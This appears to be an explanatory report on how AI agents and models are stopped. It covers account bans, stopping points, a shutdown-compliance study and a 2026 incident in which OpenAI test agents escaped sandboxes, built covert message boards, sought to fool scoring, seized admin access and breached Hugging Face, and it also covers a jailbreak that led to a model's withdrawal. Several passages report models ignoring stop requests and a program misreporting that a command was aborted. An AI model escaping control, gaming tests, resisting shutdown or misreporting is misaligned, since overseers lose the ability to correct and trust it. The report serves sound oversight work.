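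The bans took ChatGPT away from both groups but left most of their operations in place. The Russian operators mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the centre published was original research by its Latin American employees, who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. These employees did not need ChatGPT to continue their work. Closing the accounts also could not remove the forged documents or articles already in circulation.

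It is unclear whether the operators came back. Antoniuk's article mentions no return, but it appeared only a day after the announcement. There is a longer record of an older case, a Russian operation that OpenAI called Stop News. OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 and described it that October. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned another set of accounts that were trying to continue the same work.

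The earlier disruption had some effect. The returning operators relied much less on AI-generated images, and a French government agency noted a drastic fall in them after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. But the operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, and OpenAI could not establish which ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so a ban at one provider may interrupt only one stage.

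Providers can also find it hard to tell a returning user from a new one. In a June 2026 case, OpenAI found that an account on the social network X had posted images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had already shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove the two operations were connected.

A banned user may be able to keep using the same model. Someone who loses a Claude account, for example, might still reach Claude through another company's app or through a separate account at Amazon.

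### Blocking a pattern of use

Determined users can exploit all these routes at once. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, so a single account could easily have looked ordinary.

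The companies allegedly bought access from resellers that spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other firms' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the training requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic therefore uses detectors to look for patterns across accounts, such as repeated requests. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might want. The prompt became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's investigators also used IP addresses and other technical details to trace accounts to the companies.

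In principle, blocking the pattern of requests still works after the user opens a new account. But it is harder to do accurately than banning an account, because a legitimate customer may also send many similar requests. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that spare legitimate customers, but it gives no error rate for its detectors. A provider also needs help to see patterns that extend beyond its own platform, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud companies and other AI developers. These measures cannot recall the answers that the accused companies have already collected.

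### Knowing which account is dangerous

When someone knows which account is causing harm, cutting it off is usually the right first step. In the hypothetical provider's case, revoking the invoice agent's key to the model would interrupt one session out of 400,000. If the alarm were false, the firm could issue a new key and pay its suppliers slightly late. A stop that disrupts so little is worth using when there is suspicion but no proof.

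Finding the right account can take longer than blocking it. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new emergency procedure, staff alerted to a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That check alone could exceed the longest delay Leon measured for a deleted key.

In a survey of 306 corporate security chiefs that MuleSoft cites, fewer than half could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft sells software for finding agents, so it has an interest in the result, but agents can be hard to tell apart in practice. If several share one key, the service they call may not be able to distinguish them, and revoking the key stops them all. Google's usage graphs group requests from all deleted keys under a single "unknown" label, so they don't show which deleted key was used for a request. A company that cannot tell which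 of its agents is misbehaving can still block its whole account, but this also stops the agents that are working properly.

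## What happens when one agent is stopped?

On a Wednesday afternoon, the firm with the invoice-paying agent decides to stop it because the bank details on several invoices look wrong. Three payments are at different stages. The bank sent 950 euros to one supplier that morning and has accepted an order to pay 1,800 euros to another on Friday. The model is drafting an instruction to pay 2,400 euros on a newer invoice.

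The firm knows which agent it means, so nobody has to search for the right account, but it still has to decide where to interrupt the agent. Perez lists six stopping points in the chain from power supply to outside service where someone can interrupt the activity. Perez says the list is not complete and the numbering is not the sequence for shutting an agent down.

| Stopping point | What stops | What continues | Who controls it | How the work can restart |
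|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model's output | New instructions from the model | Instructions the model has already issued | The model provider | The provider lifts the block, or the program calls another model |
| 2. Interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of one tool | The program and the model | The deployer | The program retries, or finds another tool or route |
| 3. The server running the agent program | The program | The model, for everyone else who uses it | The deployer or its cloud company | A new copy of the program reads the saved log |
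| 4. The servers running the model | All answers from those servers | The program, including tool calls it has already made | The model provider | Other servers or another provider take over |
| 5. The chips | New purchases, under current export controls | Chips already in use | The chip maker or a regulator | The work moves to other chips |
| 6. The power supply | Machines that depend on that supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | The electricity company or datacentre operator | Power returns, or another site takes over |

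### Three payments and six stops

None of these stops would bring back the 950 euros or cancel Friday's payment. Both are now up to the bank, whose computers are not on the list. Perez makes the general point that, after a stop, pending actions continue and completed changes remain.

The stops affect the draft differently. If the provider cuts off the model's output halfway through the instruction, the program receives an incomplete reply and should discard it, but some programs don't. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent programs, warns that a program may carry out the half-written instruction. If the provider cuts off the output a second later, the instruction is already complete and the program sends it to the bank.

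Disconnecting the bank tool blocks the draft even if the model finishes writing it, and it affects no other customer. It is probably the best of the six options for this emergency, but the agent may have another way to get the payment made. If it can send email, it could ask the bookkeeper to make the payment by hand. The disconnected program also can't cancel Friday's payment, so a person needs a separate bank login to cancel it.

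Shutting down the firm's server stops the draft unless the program has already sent it. The cloud company's software may treat the shutdown as a crash and restart the program. If the provider instead shuts down every server running the model, it interrupts 400,000 sessions to stop one draft, and the agent program keeps retrying.

Export controls would have no effect by Friday, because they restrict who can buy chips and do not affect chips already in use. Controls built into the chips might work faster. Cutting the power at one of the provider's sites would move the session to another site through failover. Cutting it at the cloud company's site would stop the agent program but could damage its log. Joshi's program passes each log entry to the operating system, so the entry is safe if the program stops but may be lost if the machine loses power. To protect against power loss, the program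 would have to write each entry to disk immediately, which is slower. Cutting the power might therefore destroy the firm's only record of whether the 2,400 euros were sent.

What needs to be shut down also depends on where a pending payment is held. If the agent program itself had held the 1,800-euro order until Friday, shutting it down would have stopped the payment, provided nobody restarted the program.

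### Reaching a safe state

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state". Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found that none defines that state or specifies the order of steps for reaching it. Only one, a Chinese regulation, partly covers what to preserve. It requires a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records.

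For the invoice agent, a reasonable definition has three parts. The agent cannot start another payment, no unreviewed payment is waiting anywhere, and the firm knows the outcome of every payment the agent attempted. The firm could reach that state as follows:

1. Disconnect the bank tool and ask the bank to block the agent's credential, but leave the program and its log in place.
2. Have the bookkeeper cancel Friday's payment at the bank.
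3. Find every payment order that the log shows as started but not finished, and ask the bank whether it arrived.
4. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs, stop any other agents that this one started, and clear messages waiting for it.
5. Copy the log and shut down the program.
6. Cancel the agent's remaining credentials, then check the bank's and the provider's records for requests that arrived after the stop.
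7. Ask the supplier or the bank to return the 950 euros, if that payment was wrong.

The firm cuts off the bank tool first because the draft is harmless once it cannot reach the bank. If the firm stopped the program first, the cloud company might restart it with a working bank credential. The order differs for other agents. When an agent is deleting files, its owner should kill the program at once and accept an untidy log, much as a machine operator would choose a category 0 stop over a controlled one.

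Step 3 is necessary because a program can report that it has stopped something that is still running. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, an agent program he had built. It immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials. This is one developer's test of one program, and others may behave better, but it is still a good reason to check with the bank about a payment instead of trusting the agent program's message.

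The log can support these checks only if the program writes to it at the right time. Under Joshi's rule, the program records any action with lasting effects before it starts, and records the result before showing it to anyone. If the program stops between these two steps, the log contains an action without a result. The restarted program should mark the outcome as unknown and tell the model to check before repeating the action. Crewroom passed tests of this rule, but after a crash it also marks outcomes as unknown for actions that never started, which makes extra work for whoever checks them.

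Besides the log, the firm should keep the agent's instructions, the model's name and version, a list of the agent's credentials and scheduled jobs, and the bank's reference numbers. It should also note who ordered each step and when. If the firm's log and the bank's records differ on a payment, the bank's records show where the money is.

Step 7 may fail. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), rollback includes an action to compensate for each effect the agent has already had outside its own system. For the 950 euros, that action is a refund, which an honest supplier would probably agree to but a fraudster would not. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer AI agents, therefore recommends human approval before an agent takes an irreversible action outside its own system.

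### How a stopped agent starts again

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined 30 incidents that users of three coding agents had reported publicly. Users' attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six incidents, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the remaining eight, the users did not try or the outcome is unknown. Yan picked well-documented cases, so these numbers don't measure how often stops fail in general, but the incidents show several ways work can continue after a person thinks it has ended.

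A scheduled job can start an agent when nobody is watching. One user in Yan's study set an hourly job to run 17 times and counted 116 runs in the logs. If someone stopped the invoice agent's session on Wednesday, a job that opens the mailbox every morning could start a new session on Thursday. Joshi recommends that messages waiting for an agent survive a restart, which is sensible after a crash, but an instruction to pay an invoice could then also survive a deliberate stop.

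Agents can also start other agents, often called sub-agents. Suppose the invoice agent has started one that emails suppliers about missing paperwork. If the sub-agent runs inside the same program, a well-designed stop reaches it. If it runs at another company, it can carry on sending emails after its parent has gone. (Agents that coordinate in large groups create further problems.)

Before a new copy of the program resumes from saved memory, it has to check whether the old one crashed or someone stopped it. Joshi warns that a crash marker can remain after a deliberate stop, and the restarted program then resumes work that a person had ended.

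Restoring an agent from a perfect copy of its saved state can still be dangerous, because the world has changed since the state was saved. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that a correctly restored agent can combine memories, assumptions and outside effects that never existed together. The failures it lists include outdated information about other systems and outside effects missing from the saved record. Suppose the bookkeeper cancels Friday's payment and someone later restores the agent from Wednesday's backup. The agent remembers approving the invoice, finds no payment at the bank, and could reasonably conclude that it should resend the order.

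After two restarts, one user in Yan's study found that a coding agent's latest conversation had disappeared and that an old checkpoint offered a Continue button. The user did not press it, because doing so might have repeated steps that had already had real effects. Yan recommends that software show what it will replay before it offers to continue, and that it restore the conversation separately from files and outside services.

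Some agent programs run on users' own computers, where the model provider cannot shut them down. The provider can refuse the program's requests to the model, but a command that the program has already started may run to the end. If the model also runs on the user's computer, from open weights, the provider receives no requests that it could refuse. Only someone who controls the computer can stop the program directly, although outside services can still revoke its credentials.

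A program that can switch between providers may unintentionally defeat a stop. It may be unable to distinguish a provider that has cut it off from one with a technical fault, and the normal response to a fault is to try a backup. Joshi found that a program can even mistake its own stop command for another failure if the command arrives while the program is waiting to retry or changing models. The firm can prevent this by recording the stop somewhere the program must check before every request, whichever model it uses.

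### Giving the agent a name

To stop an agent that uses several companies' services, those companies need a common way to identify it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work across the internet. If a firm calls its agent "invoices-2", for example, its bank can't tell from that name which agent to stop.

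*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, so that people could trace an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) later worked out how such a scheme might work. Each identifier has one part for the AI system, shared by everyone who uses it, and another for one user's session. It comes with information such as safety tests, past incidents, and links to any agents that started this one or that it started. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane but can also lead to information about others of the same type.

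One example in the paper is an agent that uses many websites to recommend things to buy and watch. It malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. Each website can revoke the agent's key or block its internet address, but the agent can move on to new websites, and a key for one website does not identify the agent at another. With a shared identifier, several websites could report the same agent to its deployer, which could investigate and shut it down, though the deployer might not respond.

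They also suggest answers to some questions about whether a system is still the same one after someone restarts or changes it. A session that a user reloads from saved records would keep its identifier. If two branches continue from the same conversation, each would get its own identifier with a link to their common origin. A fine-tuned model would get a new system identifier linked to the old one. The firm that accidentally restored its invoice agent on a second server could use these links to find both copies.

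If every payment order carried the agent's identifier, the bank could also find and hold all of that agent's pending orders, including Friday's payment, which none of the six stops can reach. The bank would have to agree to do this.

The scheme is designed for companies that run AI systems on behalf of users, and Chan and colleagues leave the details for self-run systems to later work. The invoice agent is partly self-run, because the firm operates the program. Attackers could also copy another agent's identifier, users could lend theirs, and a user could paste an old conversation into a new session to break the link between the two sessions. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

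A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), compares an agent's identity to the process number that an operating system gives each running program. An administrator can use that number to stop one program and leave the rest running. The comparison is helpful, but an operating system controls everything its programs run on, whereas nobody has that control over an agent whose parts are at several companies.

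The same paper notes that identifiers help only if other parties recognise them. Tools that let a user intervene in an agent's actions, or undo them, are useful to a single firm even if nobody else adopts them. A firm that wants to be able to stop its invoice agent this month should therefore start with these tools. The paper also proposes separate channels for agents, which would let a bank close its service to agents without locking out its human customers.

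### Asking an agent to stop

All of these methods force the agent to stop, whatever the model outputs. A person can also type "stop" into the conversation, but the model receives that request as more text to read, and whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.

A request to stop can also go wrong because the model misunderstands it. A user in Yan's study typed "STOP" when Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, began making edits the user had not requested. The agent stopped editing, but then tried to undo its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any.

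Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models comply during ordinary programming work. They cut off recordings of agents at some point in their work, inserted a request to stop, and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

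The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, using six stop requests at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain stop order to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. The researchers also ran a smaller version, without the signature check, on the two sets of test problems. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model did not comply.

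| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
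| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

When agents could check that a stop request was real, most models nearly always complied. Without that check, Fable 5 went from complying with every stop request on Terminal-Bench to ignoring almost a quarter of them. Ignoring an unverified message can be sensible, because it might be fake. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini obeyed 26 of 32, Fable obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

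In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures look more like mistakes than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

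Without the check, 77% of the non-compliant responses contained neither a stop nor a refusal, and the agent continued working. A monitor that detected only refusals would have missed these failures.

Small failure rates matter when a provider needs to stop many agents at once. If the hypothetical provider asked all 400,000 of its sessions to stop and they failed to do so at Qwen's SWE-chat rate of 6.1%, about 24,400 would keep running. Four models had no failures in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each. Even if those tests were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 0.1% would be plausible, and as many as 400 sessions would keep running at that rate. The tests reused the same 50 recordings, so the real uncertainty is larger.

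The study covers only programming work, and it measures what a model does once a request arrives, not whether an agent would try to prevent someone from sending it. It also counts a reply that agrees to stop as success, without showing that any program has ended. If the invoice agent's model gave that reply, the firm's program would still have to act on it and shut down, and someone would have to cancel Friday's payment at the bank.

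## What has to be stopped when hundreds of agents act together?

The invoice-paying agent has one task, one log and one owner, so the firm at least knows what to stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had started in separate test runs found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never set them up as a group. Shutting down everything involved took OpenAI several different stops over more than three weeks.

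OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day and is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model also took part in the attack, and the investigators caught it making mistakes, so many of their counts are estimates.

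### How separate test runs became a group

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it without some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but they all installed programs from the same internal software store.

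Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the store, and began leaving notes there. They also escaped their test environment and reached the internet.

More than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message on 8 July. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

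Most of the attackers hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so they could have passed with answers they had worked out days earlier.

The group did not depend on any one member, so ending one agent's run would have disrupted it about as little as losing one replica disrupts a large provider. About ten hours after an agent started the main board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first passed on its notes, and the second issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own test results, because the findings would help the rest.

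| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it ended | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test | Nothing | The test run and the first message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials | The first message board and the agents' control of the store | A model that had probably learned to use such boards |
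| 12 July | Many agents stopped at once for an unknown reason | The work of the main coordinators | The new message board and the other agents |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Agents still running at OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the active runs and blocked new ones | The test | Accounts and programs that agents had created, until staff removed them |
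| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the main model and its relatives and locked away the weights | All use of those models | GPT-5.6 Sol, and whatever the agents had already copied |

### The stops before the attack

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other machines. They advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as a missed warning, and OpenAI largely agrees. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. The people who led the response in July did not know about the board or its significance.

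On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a clean copy early on 6 July. The security team did this to repair a compromised server, but it also erased every message on the board, which the team had not intended as a way to cut off communication.

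OpenAI had paused several tests in the meantime and restarted them on 7 July. The earliest runs in the investigators' records began at about 21:00 UTC that day. Agents posted the first message on a new channel at 16:01 the next day, 19 hours later, using a method that did not need the revoked credentials.

OpenAI thinks the agents probably found it so quickly because the main model was partly trained while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Cleaning the store removed the messages but left the model's weights unchanged, so a habit learned in training would remain.

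### The stops during and after the attack

The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suspect that some outside process killed the agents, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together.

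This accident tested whether stopping the leaders stops the group. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows that the remaining agents collected more Hugging Face credentials that afternoon and downloaded the company's source code about 23 hours after the coordinators had gone. By 13 July, another agent was coordinating much of the remaining work.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion that day by locking the agents out, which it could do without knowing whose they were. It also contacted the cloud company Modal, where the agents had taken over a customer's rented machine and were using it as a base. OpenAI still did not know about its part in the attack. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

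The agents kept running at OpenAI after the lockout. One of them attributed the error messages to an overloaded server and decided to wait for it to recover. Over the next six days, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

A monitoring alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37 and had blocked new ones by the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, they also closed 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six programs. Agents had created these accounts and programs, and later agents could have used them if responders had only stopped the test runs. In a similar case on 19 July, agents running on a third model, also internal, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

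By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model and closely related models, and they restricted access to the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down a little-used checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) that staff had missed. Although OpenAI controlled every known copy, it took six days after the first reported shutdown to find the last one.

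OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers. The company later found that running models with ChatGPT's normal agent program and instructions could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would therefore have cut off customers largely because of how OpenAI had configured the model for an experiment.

### Where the group began and ended

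The system extended beyond any single agent, run or model. The attack continued after its leading agents had stopped, the message boards connected agents from separate runs, and at least three models took part in the wider incident. The message boards come closest to marking the group's boundary, because agents joined the group by reading and writing there.

Another way to stop the group was to close the channel, which falls under tool interfaces in Perez's list of six stopping points. Thousands of agents would then have kept working on their tests separately. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even long-running agents could not have reached alone. For example, one agent asked the board for Hugging Face credentials, another found some, and hundreds of agents joined the attack that followed. Closing the store would have interrupted other research jobs that installed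 software from it, but OpenAI later removed it from that research environment.

The channel also helped OpenAI identify the agents that had joined it. OpenAI searched agent transcripts for the name of the channel's main message area and found 1,196 agents. Anyone who shuts down such a channel should therefore keep a copy of its contents, as OpenAI did when it took the store offline on 5 July.

However, closing one channel may not be enough. OpenAI estimates that the main message area carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store, but agents also exchanged files through Hugging Face datasets and an account at another company. A single agent can also do damage without communicating with others. In May, one had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential while looking for a missing file.

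The agents had their own stop commands, "HOLD" and "VETO", which they posted to keep others from interfering with shared work. Other agents often complied, but in one case an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and another complained that its requests to pause had gone unanswered. OpenAI's staff could in principle have posted a stop command too. But anyone on the board could use any name, so before 13 July their command would have looked like a message from another agent. On that date, some agents began signing messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally impersonated another.

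### Would one early halt have been enough?

A much simpler reading of the incident is that OpenAI failed because it did not recognise the danger, and that nobody needed to work out which agents belonged to the group. OpenAI was running all of these agents in its own tests, and it could have halted every test without cutting off any customers.

If OpenAI had halted its tests on 27 June and kept them off until it had secured the store and checked the model, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened, because the runs behind it did not start until 7 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no further actions by the agents after responders began stopping the runs on 19 July. An early halt would also have been much less disruptive than what followed. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late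 August.

But the halt would have had to be long and broad enough. OpenAI paused several tests in early July, but agents were communicating again within a day of the restart. An order that covered only tests would have missed the training runs in which agents first used the store to communicate. After 11 July, a halt at OpenAI would no longer have been enough by itself. The agents had published some of what they took and installed programs on Hugging Face's servers, and somebody would still have had to clean that up.

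Recognising the danger also depended on seeing the agents as a group, and OpenAI's failure was mainly that it did not. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board, but they apparently treated it as odd behaviour in one test run and do not seem to have realised that it could make many separate agents more dangerous together.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of monitors, which are AI programs that check other models' reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour and start the 30-minute limit mentioned earlier. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, OpenAI would expect them to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

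OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Another planned tool would let responders stop runs by type of work, type of agent or test, without finding each run separately.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time for a 30-minute check. But OpenAI improved those monitors using lessons from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch a different one. An earlier alarm also might not have helped without the new rule, because staff dismissed the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the breach.

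Even with the rule, staff may not know what to pause when an alert arrives. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33 UTC, about two hours before agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys for OpenAI's security tools. But the alert concerned unusual use of the store's credentials, and staff only later linked it to ExploitGym. To comply in time, they might have had to pause everything that used the store.

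*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September that tested the new arrangements. An agent in a training run began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because this time the monitoring had worked. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, a far broader stop than ending the one run.

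### Control Room

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its research runs. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these runs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring that produce the alerts, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations, with people responding at the end.

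*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how a task is stopped. The monitoring system sends Control Room the task's identifier. When the task next requests output from a model, the software checks its permission and refuses the request. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, much like the delay after someone deletes a key. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

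If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it. A fault could therefore interrupt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. That is a reasonable tradeoff for research, but a similar interruption would be much harder to accept in OpenAI's public products, which have separate controls.

In July, Control Room could probably have cut off all 1,200 agents in under a minute, but only after someone had identified their tasks among tens of thousands or decided to stop every run. Even then, the messages would have remained in the store, and Hugging Face would still have had to replace its stolen credentials and remove the agents' programs from its servers.

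## What happens when a whole model is withdrawn?

OpenAI could shut off access to its research model in July 2026 without affecting customers, because it had never released the model. Anthropic had a harder task on Friday 12 June, when it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide, three days after launching them. It did so because the US government had ordered it to keep both models away from foreigners.

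The two products were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix security flaws.

### From the order to the error message

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude and is a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon called administration officials on the Thursday night, and at least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

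Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. Anthropic left the model up. At 5:21 pm Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" anywhere or to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States.

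Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection can suggest which country a user is in, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in Ohio. Passport checks on account holders would not have been enough, because many people reach a model through their employer's software. A guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that foreign employees could be using such a model indirectly, through internal tools that send it requests automatically. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

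The developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute until it stopped answering. His log, a copy of Amazon's status notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and a notice from the reseller APIYI (2026) show how the cutoff spread.

| Eastern time, 12 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the order |
| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still worked for Willison in the Claude app and Claude Code |
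| 9:26 pm | Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answered Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | The script received an error telling it to use Opus 4.8 |
| 10:25 pm | APIYI, which bought its access through Amazon, announced that it had paused sales |

The model was gone from Anthropic's API 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Switching it off probably took little of that time, since Willison's access ended in the minute between two tests, and Anthropic's leaders spent some of the evening arguing with the government.

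### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an early report of the order, gives the government's side. One official said that the jailbreak had raised national security fears and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Another official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos.

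The nationality rule seems to have been a way to get the model withdrawn. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

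Anthropic's later tests support this. Older and weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, says that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the fixes into test scripts.

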